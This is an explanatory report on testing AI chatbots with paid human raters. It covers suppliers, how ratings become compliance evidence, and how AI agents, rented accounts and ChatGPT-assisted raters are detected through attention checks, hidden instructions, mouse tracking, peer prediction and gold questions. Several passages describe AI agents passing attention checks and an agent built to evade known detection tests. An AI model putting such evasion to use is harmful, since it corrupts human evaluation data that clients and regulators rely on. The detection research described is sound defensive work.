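# Testing AI systems with large networks of paid human raters: quality control and value as evidence

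## How paid human testing of AI works and what it is said to prove

Companies that build AI systems test them in three main ways. They run the system on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They have a second AI model, called an AI judge, grade the output. In a crowd test, they pay people, sometimes thousands in dozens of countries, to use the system, rate its answers and look for failures.

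A rater is a person who judges an AI system's behaviour for pay. Suppliers also call raters evaluators, testers, annotators or contributors, but the work is much the same. The rater receives an item, which may be a single answer, a whole conversation or two answers side by side, and records a judgement of it. The practice is much older than chatbots. Appen, an Australian data company, dates its human evaluation of search results to 2003 in a timeline in *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models*.

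Developers mostly use the ratings for engineering decisions, such as which of two versions to keep and what to fix before launch. Some suppliers now also offer them as evidence to a regulator, board or customer that a system is safe or complies with a rule. A result good enough for choosing between two drafts of a chatbot may be much too weak to show safety or compliance.

### Four kinds of supplier

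An open task marketplace lets a client post small jobs that any approved worker can take. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Clients set a price for each task, usually a few cents, and paid only after accepting the work, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who did this work full time before becoming an organiser for the workers, recalls that the jobs included surveys, AI training, content moderation and government work. She also dealt with problems such as mass rejections of finished work. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but the company has not said how many were still active at the end.

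Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, announced the marketplace's closure in late August and shut it on 30 September. Amazon also removed the Mechanical Turk workforce from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two of its cloud services through which companies ordered data labels and human reviews, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). It gave no reason beyond an unspecified "assessment". Krista Pawloski of Turkopticon, the workers' advocacy group, told CNBC that the platform had been in decline for years while workers moved to competitors. A 2023 study had found that up to 46% of its workers used AI models to do the tasks. The closure took income from workers and also affects the evidence, because a large share of the published research on crowd raters drew on Mechanical Turk workers, whom nobody can now hire through the platform.

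An opt-in research panel is a pool of people who signed themselves up to take part in studies. Prolific, which began by recruiting participants for academic research, is a familiar example. The operator keeps a profile of each member and invites those who fit a study. Nobody knows how likely any given member of the public was to end up in the pool. In a probability sample, by contrast, everyone in the population had a known, non-zero chance of selection, which lets statisticians draw conclusions about the population from the sample. The distinction between opt-in panels and other suppliers has blurred, and The Next Web lists Prolific with Scale AI and Mercor among the companies that now recruit people to train models.

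Contractor networks recruit workers for AI laboratories and manage them project by project. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, whose workers include coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists and whose top rates reach $150 an hour or more. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, told Nieman Lab that most of her projects for Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, averaged $17 to $20 an hour. She worked mainly in half-hour blocks, reading real, anonymised chats with products like Meta AI or ChatGPT and rating the replies against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Google buys this kind of work from several firms. According to a Guardian report excerpted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), thousands of raters work on Google's models and check, among other things,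 whether a new model's responses are safe for users.

The most detailed public account of this work comes from a leak. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from internal guides, Slack channels and real prompts that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads what the user wrote, summarises what the user seems to want, and then judges a set of generated replies. According to the guidelines described by Miranda (2026) in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*, each prompt has four replies. The contractor marks at least three passages in each reply, explains what is right or wrong with them, and scores the reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement). The guide's examples of faults include using too many emojis for the context.

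Project Lily is meant to improve the model, and nobody has presented its scores as proof of compliance. Its contractors do the same task as raters in a crowd test, using real conversations. They see no usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the user has asked before and roughly where the user lives. OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal details, and admits that it makes mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that other laboratories do similar work. Anthropic has human reviewers for users who switch the setting on, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. With real conversations, testers don't have to guess what users ask, but a few hundred readers can see only a small fraction of what ChatGPT's more than 900 million users write.

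Crowdtesting firms tested software before they tested AI. Their testers looked for bugs in apps and websites in their own countries, using their own phones and often poor internet connections. In the market definition at the top of its *Global App Testing Reviews*, the research company Gartner divides these firms into those with vetted communities, where the firm verifies each person before a client meets them, and those with unvetted ones. Global App Testing and Testlio both advertise vetted testers, and both now sell AI evaluation to the same kind of client. But evaluating AI can require subject knowledge that app testing does not, since anyone can see that a payment button does nothing when pressed, while a tester must already know medicine to tell a wrong medical answer from a right one.

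### One crowd test from start to finish

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chatbot called Tilia on its website in Germany, Poland and Portugal. Tilia answers customers' questions about non-prescription medicines, and the chain wants to know whether the chatbot is safe to release.

Nobody can rate that question as it stands, so the work begins with scoping. On *AI GroundTruth*, the page for its AI evaluation service, Global App Testing asks clients to describe their product and promises in return a crowd profile, a scenario outline and a fixed price, mostly within five business days. Projects start at around $10,000. For Tilia, scoping might produce a narrower question, such as whether the answers about painkillers contain advice that could harm an adult customer. The narrowing is necessary, but it means the test will not cover children, cough syrup or herbal remedies.

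The next step is to recruit raters. Global App Testing lets clients select testers by country, device, operating system, language and their own criteria. Testlio's *De-risk every AI release before it goes live* describes software that matches testers to a project based on factors including domain expertise, certifications and knowledge of the local market. The pharmacy chain decides on 180 raters, 60 in each country. Whether any of them should be pharmacists depends as much on cost as on method.

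The raters then receive instructions that define "harmful", give examples and explain the rating screen. Testlio uses standard rubrics, and written charters for adversarial testing, so that different testers do the same job. After that, the raters work through their items, usually alone.

The supplier checks raters' work both during the task and afterwards. It can include attention checks, which are questions that anyone who read the instructions would get right, and gold questions, which have a reference answer that the supplier treats as correct. Global App Testing also promotes some of its best testers to moderators, who review the results. The company's *Work collaboratively with our people and platform* calls them "the unsung heroes of the crowd" but gives no figure for how often they overrule a rater.

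Last, an analyst turns thousands of judgements into a report, with more freedom than readers can see from the result. Say that three raters judged each of 100 answers from Tilia. All three found 80 of the answers safe, one of the three objected to another 14, and two or three objected to the remaining 6. The analyst could report that 94% of the answers were safe by going with the majority, or 80% by failing any answer that drew an objection. Going with the majority can also mean overruling the best-informed rater, since the lone objector may have been the only one who knew anything about drugs.

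### Three ways to set the task

A customer tells Tilia that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the reference answer is not to combine them without asking her doctor. One version of Tilia replies warmly that ibuprofen is fine if she takes it with food. Another tells her, rather curtly, to speak to her doctor first because of the bleeding risk.

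Raters can score each reply on a scale, as in Project Lily. These scores are easy to average, but the average hides how much raters disagreed and why. If all ten raters give the curt reply a 5, its mean is 5. The warm reply has the same mean if five raters give it a 7 because it is friendly and five give it a 3 because they doubt the advice. Scores also depend on the question, since the same person will give different numbers for "How good is this reply?" and "How safe is this reply?"

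Raters can instead choose between the two replies, which people often find easier than giving a score. If seven of the ten prefer the warm reply, it has a win rate of 70%. This is a good way to pick a version, but it doesn't show whether either version is good enough, since one reply would still win if both were dangerous. A legal requirement normally sets some minimum, and a win rate alone cannot show that a system has reached it.

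Free exploration uses no prepared items. Raters get a goal and some time, talk to Tilia as they like, and file a report whenever something goes wrong. Global App Testing sells this as "adversarial exploration" and acknowledges that its contributors are "not specialist red teams", a red team being a group of experts who attack a system on purpose. The result is a list of failures. Each failure can be strong evidence, because a pharmacist can read the logged conversation and confirm that the advice was dangerous, whoever found it. The number of failures is harder to interpret. Twelve found in 20 hours would indicate a very different chatbot from twelve found in 2,000 hours, and several of the twelve may be the same failure found repeatedly.

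### What the sellers claim

Global App Testing (2026) launched AI GroundTruth on 3 March 2026 at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, calling it the "first ever human-centred GenAI evaluation service". The company says the service uses more than 120,000 professional evaluators in over 190 countries, who assess AI output for "trust, safety, and Responsible AI compliance" before a product reaches the market. It argues that most firms rely on benchmarks and AI judges, which miss cultural missteps and edge cases (rare or unusual situations in which a system may fail).

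These are a seller's claims about its own product, and "first" is hard to accept because other firms have long sold human evaluation. The figure of 120,000 is the size of the whole crowd, which Global App Testing also offers for testing apps and websites. Elsewhere the company counts 145,035 professional testers and up to a million amateurs. Spread evenly over 190 countries, 120,000 people comes to about 630 per country, before filtering for age, language or a warfarin prescription. No client gets all 120,000, so it would be far more useful to know how many raters worked on a given test and how the firm chose them.

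The launch announcement also reports that an unnamed conversational AI platform used the service before a release in Southeast Asia and found 18 "cultural misalignments" and 3 "critical trust-breaking moments". This is plausible and was probably useful to the client. But the counts came from something like free exploration, and the announcement does not give the number of conversations testers held or define "critical".

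Some companies go further and say their testing can support compliance. Global App Testing markets AI GroundTruth to teams that need "evidence of safety and quality for buyers, boards, and/or regulators". Appen lists "bias & compliance audits" among its products, and Testlio tells clients that its testers validate models against the EU AI Act and other regulations. None of the three explains how ratings would support a legal conclusion.

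### The argument in seven premises

The missing steps can be written out. The pharmacy chain has its report, in which raters in three countries found 94% of Tilia's answers safe, and it wants to conclude that Tilia meets a legal requirement. For the conclusion to follow, all of these have to be true:

1. The ratings came from the people named. The 60 Polish raters are 60 different people in Poland, and they made the judgements themselves.
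2. Those people attended and were able. They read the answers, and they could recognise bad advice about ibuprofen when they saw it.
3. Other raters would have given the same result. This is reliability: how far the figure would stay put with other raters, other items or another day.
4. The ratings measure the property claimed. This is validity. If raters marked the warm reply "safe" because it sounded kind, the 94% is a measurement of something, but not of safety.
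5. The raters stand for the people concerned. Those people are the target population, here the chain's customers, many of them older and on several medicines at once.
6. The situations tried cover those that matter, including the edge cases. One harmful answer in 5,000 will probably not turn up among 100.
7. The law accepts such a result for what it demands. The duty may fall on the provider, which under the EU AI Act is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. And the law may ask that party for something other than ratings.

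The report's value as evidence is how much it should change a careful reader's confidence that Tilia meets the requirement. Because the argument needs all seven premises, modest doubts add up. A reader who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 48% sure of all seven (0.9⁷). In practice the doubts are connected, since careless raters weaken both the second premise and the fourth. Depending on how the doubts are connected, the figure can be anywhere from 30%, if no two premises ever fail together, to 90%, if the premises only ever fail all at once. If a premise fails, the report has not shown that Tilia is safe, though Tilia may still be safe.

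Showing that Tilia can give dangerous advice takes much less evidence than showing that it is safe. If one rater logs the reply that approves ibuprofen with warfarin, and a pharmacist confirms that it is dangerous, that is enough, and it hardly matters whether the rater was attentive, typical or Polish. The full chain is needed only for reassurance, which is what a company pays for when it wants to show compliance. Adding raters strengthens only some of the links. Another thousand would make the 94% figure more precise and might find a few more unusual situations, but if the raters are mistaking kindness for safety, the new ones will make the same mistake.

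## Whether the ratings come from real people using their own judgement

The first premise of the pharmacy chain's argument is that 60 different people in Poland rated Tilia's answers themselves. A rating is authentic when it comes from the person the supplier names, that person's identity and location are what the supplier says they are, and the judgement is that person's own. An authentic rating can still be wrong, for example when a rater sincerely believes that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.

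Ratings can be inauthentic in four ways. A script, or simple program, can fill in the forms by fixed rules or at random. An AI agent, a language model that operates a web browser, can read each item and pick a plausible answer. A real person can take the job but submit ChatGPT's answers as their own. And a real person can do the work under a false name or from a country other than the one on the account.

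There is no sharp line between an agent and a person using a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum from someone who has an AI translate the instructions to someone who hands over the whole study. Some of this use is harmless, as when a Polish rater judges an answer and has an AI correct the grammar of the comment.

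How much harm a failure does depends on the claim the ratings are meant to support. Scripts mostly add noise. AI agents and answers copied from a model replace the human opinions the chain paid for with a model's. If the same model powers Tilia, it is rating its own output. A rater's false claim about their country matters when the task needs local knowledge. A chemist in Nairobi can spot the danger of taking warfarin with ibuprofen, but may not know what Polish customers call their painkillers.

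A check that works against one failure can be useless against another.

| Failure | Checks that can catch it | What can still get past them |
|---|---|---|
| A script answers | Attention checks; pairs of questions whose answers have to fit together | Scripts that someone wrote for that particular task |
| An AI agent answers | Records of typing and mouse movement; instructions in text that only software can read; tests for an automated browser | Agents whose makers know the checks in advance |
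| A person passes on an AI's answer | Records of pasting and of switching between windows; peer prediction, explained below | A rater who asks an AI on another device and then clicks |
| A person lies about identity or country | Identity documents; video calls; questions about local words | Accounts that a genuine resident opened and then rented out |

### What attention checks can no longer do

Most of the evidence comes from online surveys, not from tests of AI systems. It is still the most relevant evidence available, because survey researchers recruit from the same marketplaces and panels as people who test AI systems, and both survey answers and ratings are often given by clicking a point on a scale.

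Westwood gave an AI respondent 20 attention checks from the research literature, 300 times each (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, PNAS, November 2025). The AI made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. The whole study, which also covered personality scales, opinion questions and much else, collected 43,800 answers, and some accounts mistakenly use that total as the number of attention-check trials.

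The agent also handled questions designed to expose it as an AI. One had instructions for people to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time. Others were "reverse shibboleths", requests for something easy for an AI but hard for nearly all people, such as writing FORTRAN code. The agent declined 97.7% of these.

Passing an attention check used to be decent evidence that a rater was a person who was reading the questions, because only people could read them. Now some agents, including Westwood's, pass at least as often as people do, so a pass does almost nothing to rule those agents out. Attention checks still catch careless people, as they were designed to do.

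Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, compared seven detection methods for his employer, Prolific. He tested them on about 125 people and five AI agents, which each completed a survey 25 times. Attention checks caught 32% of the agents' attempts and wrongly flagged 14% of the people. A set of visual illusions caught every agent attempt but also flagged 29% of the people. Mouse tracking caught 94% of agent attempts and flagged 4% of the people, because human cursors wander while most agents' cursors go straight to the target. Prolific's own detector, which looks for an automated environment, caught every agent attempt and flagged no people.

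That perfect score is weaker evidence than 125 independent tests would be, because it comes from repeated runs of five agents, and runs of the same agent resemble each other. Even 125 independent catches without a miss would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%. Prolific's engineers also built the only tested agent that was designed to escape detection.

Small false alarm rates also matter when AI agents are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 raters are agents. Mouse tracking with the accuracy Gordon reports would catch 9 of them but also flag about 40 of the 990 people. If a supplier dismissed everyone flagged, about four in five of those dismissed would be honest workers.

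### How common AI agents are

Westwood showed that an AI agent can complete a survey unnoticed, and he wrote that nobody had a precise measure of how often this happens. Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and ran an automated check for agents on each respondent. The check flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on every other platform.

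Gordon concludes that the flagged respondents were mostly old-fashioned scripts rather than modern AI. Their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, he told Retraction Watch for *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, while AI agents that his team put through the same survey beat the humans on nearly every measure. The study also found that differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms were several times larger than any effect of AI. Respondents from panels that a company recruits and runs itself did best, and those from marketplaces that resell access to other firms' respondents did worst.

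Prolific funded this study, and the result suits its business of selling access to a panel it runs itself. Two of the authors work there and a third used to advise it; the academics among the others told Retraction Watch that the firm had not paid them for their contributions. Westwood, who turned down an invitation to take part, pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said that nobody can verify the claims because the company has not made its detector available to outside researchers. A later open letter from Prolific's chief executive, *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), makes the stake clearer: it cites the study and reminds customers that anyone who finds an AI agent in a study gets back twice the cost of that response.

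In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood withheld his code, so others cannot check his central claims either. PNAS rejected their letter in May 2026, and they published it themselves. Gordon is one of the co-authors, and Rothschild is a former adviser to Prolific. In their main argument, they distinguish between people who get AI help with an answer, agents that complete a survey after somebody gives them the link, and agents that operate on a platform by themselves. Westwood demonstrated the second kind. To remain on a managed panel, an agent would also need a believable account history, and would have to pass device checks and evade searches for groups of accounts that behave alike.

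This is a fair point about what Westwood showed, and it gives some reason to expect fewer agents on a well-run panel than on an open marketplace. But we still don't know how many there are, because an agent good enough to evade detection would appear in Gordon's data as a good human participant.

The best independent measurement so far comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers first gave 12 possible tests for detecting AI agents to 211 people in person. They dropped tests that were so hard for people that failing them was not evidence of AI, and kept the five that few people and many agents failed, including tests based on typing patterns and hidden instructions. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five. Online, the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 8.6–19.6% on five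 other platforms and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific rate was not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate.

These percentages are well above Gordon's, most likely because they count more than agents. The typing test flags certain patterns of pasting, so a person who pastes in text from ChatGPT may fail it, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues acknowledge that people who break the rules could account for some failures. Gordon's check tests only for automation, so it doesn't count people who paste in chatbot text. Together, the two studies suggest that autonomous agents were rare in 2026 on platforms that check identity, that automated answers of some sort were common on Mechanical Turk, and that many real people were getting help from AI.

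Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could evade their tests. The tests caught all six agents built by people who had not seen the tests. A seventh maker, who knew the tests in full, built an agent that passed all four it attempted. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The researchers take this as a sign that nobody would bother, which sounds right for surveys. But $6.23 for 22.5 minutes is under $17 an hour, and contractor networks for AI work pay that much or far more, so cost is a weaker defence for expert rating than for surveys.

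Knowing the tests let the seventh agent through, which also explains some of the secrecy on both sides. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson, of the survey company CloudResearch, reports that his firm has now caught fully autonomous agents, in less than 0.1% of its traffic, but declines to describe how because that would help their makers. Clients then have to trust the supplier's claim. One way to check such a claim is a blind trial, in which outsiders score a detector without seeing how it works. Slides from an April 2026 event of the market research publisher Quirk's (2026) describe a planned contest of this kind, with 500 people and 500 runs of each competing agent. Only the judges, at MIT, would know which is which. The score would count missed agents and wrongly flagged people equally.

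A few false respondents can change a result. Westwood calculated that in seven national polls before the 2024 US election, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, between 10 and 52 biased ones would have changed which candidate was ahead. The same arithmetic applies when raters compare two versions of a chatbot and one wins by 51% to 49%. A few false raters matter much less when the margin is wide.

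### Real people in the wrong place

Leib Litman, a psychologist who co-founded CloudResearch, suspected that people were producing the bad survey data that researchers blamed on bots. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a series of studies that he and his colleagues ran between 2018 and 2023 on Mechanical Turk workers with a record of poor answers. They showed the workers pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as the vegetable that Americans call an eggplant and Indians call a brinjal. Of the problem respondents, 96% gave the Indian names.

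The same people made mistakes typical of humans. They said yes more often than no, perhaps hoping to qualify for more studies, and they guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number. When Litman's team then invited respondents it suspected of being bots to video interviews, people turned up. The team also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale.

The vocabulary test shows which variety of English someone learned, which may not match where they live. An Indian engineer in Texas might well say "brinjal". Litman also has a company to promote, and the studies covered workers on one marketplace who were already known for bad data. But the interviews are hard to explain away, and other work supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (2022) names people outside the US who enter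 US-only studies as one of the largest sources of poor data on Mechanical Turk.

The trade in accounts has since reached AI work, where it pays better. Two reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that traded accounts for Prolific, Outlier (Scale AI's contractor platform) and other platforms. Posing as a Spaniard called Bartolome, they met "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number and wanted a Spanish resident to open an Outlier account for him to use. He said he prepared ten such accounts a day for work. The reporters began the sign-up but stopped when they were asked for Bartolome's photo ID.

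Next, they posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to whoever did the work. Six people in Kenya discussed terms with them. One showed them a Canadian account he had used the week before and said its owner let him keep half the earnings. Another claimed to run a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

This evidence doesn't show how common the practice is. Sellers exaggerate, and some are swindlers. The reporters paid $100 for an account that never arrived. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts, and the 40 blocked accounts suggest that it catches some. But an identity check at sign-up doesn't show who does the work later, unless the platform checks again.

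Many of these hidden workers may be good at the job. The man with the Canadian account offered maths, chemistry and biology. But a report on "60 raters in Poland" would be false, and that might matter to the pharmacy chain. Also, if one person or team holds several accounts, three accounts that pass the same answer from Tilia may reflect only one opinion.

### Raters who ask an AI

Some contractors hired to judge AI output use AI to do it, although the companies that hire them forbid this. After his report on Project Lily, Cox interviewed three people who did contract work for OpenAI (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026). One said colleagues lose their jobs "all the time" for using AI. Another admitted using AI and shared what looked like a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three,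 said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

The internal rules Cox obtained show how hard it is to confirm that a contractor used AI. Under these rules, reviewers who check other contractors' work must not use AI detection software, because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They may not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, in case the contractor learns to hide it. This secrecy makes sense for catching people, but it prevents a wrongly accused rater from responding to the evidence.

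Nobody has a good current estimate of how many raters use AI to answer for them. The most quoted figure, 33–46%, is out of date: it comes from a 2023 study of Mechanical Turk workers summarising text. In a 2024 sample from Prolific, 34% of participants said they had used AI on open-ended questions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, still puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third.

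Safeguards seem to lower the rate of AI use a good deal. When Rilla and colleagues ran a pilot on Prolific without any, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. In the main study they blocked pasting and added bot checks, and 4.7% tried to copy or paste. They also hid an instruction in white text, which caught 1.6%. The 45% may include people who were only moving their own text around. The 2025 version of the paper refers at one point to "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions, but the 2026 version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, reports only that 45% copied or pasted. The 4.7% leaves out anyone who typed out an AI's answer by hand, and the researchers did find identical nonsense from several participants who had passed every check.

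Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowds, 44 had seen answers they took to be AI-written. This much-quoted figure is a share of researchers, so it doesn't show how many answers were AI-written. Among researchers with more than five years' experience it was 60%, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at noticing such answers. Of the 44, 29.5% took no action against the workers, and 13.6% kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them. The most common purpose of the 100 researchers' studies was to evaluate the output of AI models.

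Nearly all of this concerns writing. A rater who only has to click "safe" saves less effort by asking an AI, but is still tempted to ask if they don't understand the item. In Brazil, according to Tech Policy Press, content moderators working under pressure and without adequate guidelines used ChatGPT to help them classify material. Raters are more tempted to use an AI for tasks like those in Project Lily, which are more tedious because they require a written reason for each score, but reviewers can examine those written reasons.

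Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies. This person chose answers at random, or deliberately picked the worst ones to sabotage the models' training. Cox does not report that the contractor was dismissed. Identity checks and AI detectors would not catch this behaviour, because the rater is a real person who uses no AI, but gold questions or a comparison with other raters might.

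### Peer prediction

A click has no writing style to analyse, and for many items nobody knows the right answer. Peer prediction methods score raters under these conditions, using only how their answers relate to one another's. They rely on the idea that two people who both read an item carefully will agree on it more often than their general habits would predict. Someone who always answers "safe" will often agree with others too, but will agree just as often when their answer on one item is compared with other raters' answers on different items.

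AI use breaks the basic method. Two raters who copy the same model agree with each other beautifully, so they look like two careful people. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, repair it by asking whether raters still agree once the AI's opinion has been taken into account. For a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", their method works like this:

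1. The client has an AI model label the same items.
2. The client sorts the items into those the AI called safe and those it called unsafe, and works within one group at a time.
3. The rater gets a point for each item on which a randomly chosen peer gave the same answer.
4. The rater loses a point if that answer also matches what the peer said about a different item, picked at random from the same group.
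5. The rater's score is the average over all items, with each group weighted by its size.

Suppose the AI calls half of Tilia's answers safe and half unsafe, and is wrong about 20% of each half. Two careful raters who are always right agree on every item. Within the group the AI called safe, their ratings of two different items match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so each scores 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. A rater who copies the AI calls everything in that group safe. This matches a careful rater 80% of the time, whether they rate the same item or different ones, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers always match within the group, so they also score zero. Without the sorting in step 2, two copiers would each have scored 0.5, the same as two careful raters.

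Random answers also score zero. A saboteur who always picks the wrong answer scores −0.32 rather than zero, because being wrong every time requires judging which answer is right.

With more than two possible answers, "the same answer" is too crude, because a 6 and a 7 on a seven-point scale also go together. The method then looks at how often each pair of answers h and l occurs on the same item, given the AI's label k, and compares this with what chance would produce:

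Δ(h, l | k) = P(h, l | k) − P(h | k) × P(l | k)

A pair counts as agreement if Δ is positive. The client has to estimate Δ from the ratings, which is risky if a large share of the raters are cheating.

The method depends on careful people's answers having something in common that the client's AI labels don't capture. It can be guaranteed to work against every form of cheating only if those labels account for everything that the cheats' AI answers share with the truth and with each other. Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that this condition generally fails on real data, where even separate runs of the same model stay correlated. A weaker condition held as long as the client used the same model as the cheats. After accounting for the client's AI labels, two people's answers had more in common than two AI answers did, or than an AI answer and a person's answer did.

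The weaker condition is enough to deal with raters who rate some items honestly and copy or guess the rest. It doesn't cover a rater who reads the item, consults an AI and combines the two opinions. The paper treats such blending as complex and impractical, but it seems quite likely that some conscientious raters will do something close to it by asking ChatGPT for a second opinion.

Since no real dataset records who cheated, the researchers simulated cheats by replacing some people's answers with an AI's answers, random answers, or mostly the most common answer. They used ratings of 3,459 social media comments for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and 10,461 comparisons between two AI answers. They measured the chance that the method scores a genuine rater higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The method reached 0.85 for hatefulness, 0.94 for offensiveness and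 0.91 for toxicity. On the comparisons between AI answers, the task closest to a crowd test, it reached 0.85, while the best of the older methods reached 0.70. It usually beat its own older version even when the AI labelled only half of the items.

Even at 0.85, a cheat outscores an honest rater in about 15% of pairs, so a low score justifies reviewing a rater's work but not dismissing them. The experiment also counted every original worker as honest, which is doubtful for a group recruited partly on Mechanical Turk. Its models, such as GPT-4, are old, and as models come to agree more closely with careful people, the method has less to detect.

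The pharmacy chain would face two further limits. Peer prediction needs many shared items, and in these datasets the average rater judged 73 comments or about 180 comparisons. In free exploration, every tester has different conversations with Tilia, so there are no shared answers to compare. Peer prediction also rewards agreement with other people. If one pharmacist among 60 raters keeps noticing drug interactions that the other raters and the AI miss, her answers on those items will match nobody else's, and her score will fall even though those are the judgements the chain most needs.

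## How raters are screened, checked and weighted

The pharmacy chain's second premise is that its 60 Polish raters were competent. Even if they are all who they say they are, they may still do the job badly. Competence requires attention, which means reading the instructions and Tilia's answer before judging it. A pharmacist who clicks through the items while watching television doesn't do this. Raters also need the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one, which a diligent student who has never heard of warfarin lacks. Most of the usual controls are better at detecting inattention than lack of ability.

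### Screening and attention checks

The cheapest way to screen workers is to filter them by their record, such as the share of their past jobs that clients approved. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites research that found no clear relation between such filters and the quality of the work. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) write in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers, Not Recruitment Platforms* that a low approval rate is a warning sign, but a high one gives little assurance of good work.

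A qualification test is better. Applicants judge a few sample items, and the supplier compares their answers with known ones or has an expert mark them. A test that includes the customer on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen measures some of the ability the job needs, while one that only requires applicants to repeat the instructions measures whether they read them.

Attention checks during the work are meant to detect people who have stopped reading. Each check tests attention at only one moment, and careful people sometimes fail one. Cuskley and Sulik report that in laboratory studies, 14–18% of motivated or supervised participants and up to 28% of unmotivated ones failed a common type of check. They therefore reject a participant's data only after more than one failure.

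A hypothetical example shows why this is sensible. Suppose an attentive rater fails 5% of checks, and a rater who isn't reading passes 20% by luck, as when guessing on a five-point scale. With three checks, a supplier that removes people after one failure removes 99% of the inattentive raters but also 14% of the attentive ones. If it removes people only after two failures, it still removes 90% of the inattentive raters but fewer than 1% of the attentive ones.

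Studies use attention checks so differently that knowing a study had them gives readers very little information. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of how people take advice from several AIs, excluded participants for failing the checks only if they failed three and were also among the fastest 5% to finish. That rule could remove at most 5% of participants, however many were careless. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) drew on a pool of Prolific members with experience of evaluating AI, disabled copying and pasting, and excluded 4 of 424 people for failing attention checks. Such a low count could mean that the pool was very good or that the checks were very easy.

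Checks at the start of a survey seem worthwhile. According to *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, two simple checks made the answers substantially more valid without making the samples less representative.

### Gold questions

Gold questions look like ordinary items but have known answers, so they can test attention and ability together. Suppose the chain gives each applicant ten of Tilia's answers, asks whether each is safe, and admits anyone who judges at least eight correctly. An applicant who guesses passes 5.5% of the time, because 56 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong contain at least eight right. A rater who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time.

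If a fifth of applicants guess and the others are right 90% of the time, guessers make up about 1.4% of those admitted (0.011 out of 0.755). That is a good result for ten questions. But the test is much weaker against mediocre raters, and doubling its length doesn't help much with them:

| Rater | Chance of getting 8 of 10 | Chance of getting 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Right 70% of the time | 38% | 24% |
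| Right 90% of the time | 93% | 96% |

The choice of gold questions matters as much as their number. Most of Tilia's answers are safe, so a random selection of ten could easily include eight or nine safe ones, and a rater who calls everything safe would pass. An even mix of safe and unsafe answers would prevent that. A rater who knows nothing about drug interactions can also score nine out of ten if only one question involves an interaction. The chain would learn more by scoring raters separately on the kinds of mistake it is most worried about.

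The reference answers can be wrong too, and a gold question with a wrong reference answer counts against raters who answer it correctly. Klie and colleagues found that among datasets whose makers estimated their own error rate, the median estimate was 6%. The makers of TACRED, a dataset for training language software, inspected 300 items and estimated 6.7%. Another team later checked every item and found an error rate of 23.9%.

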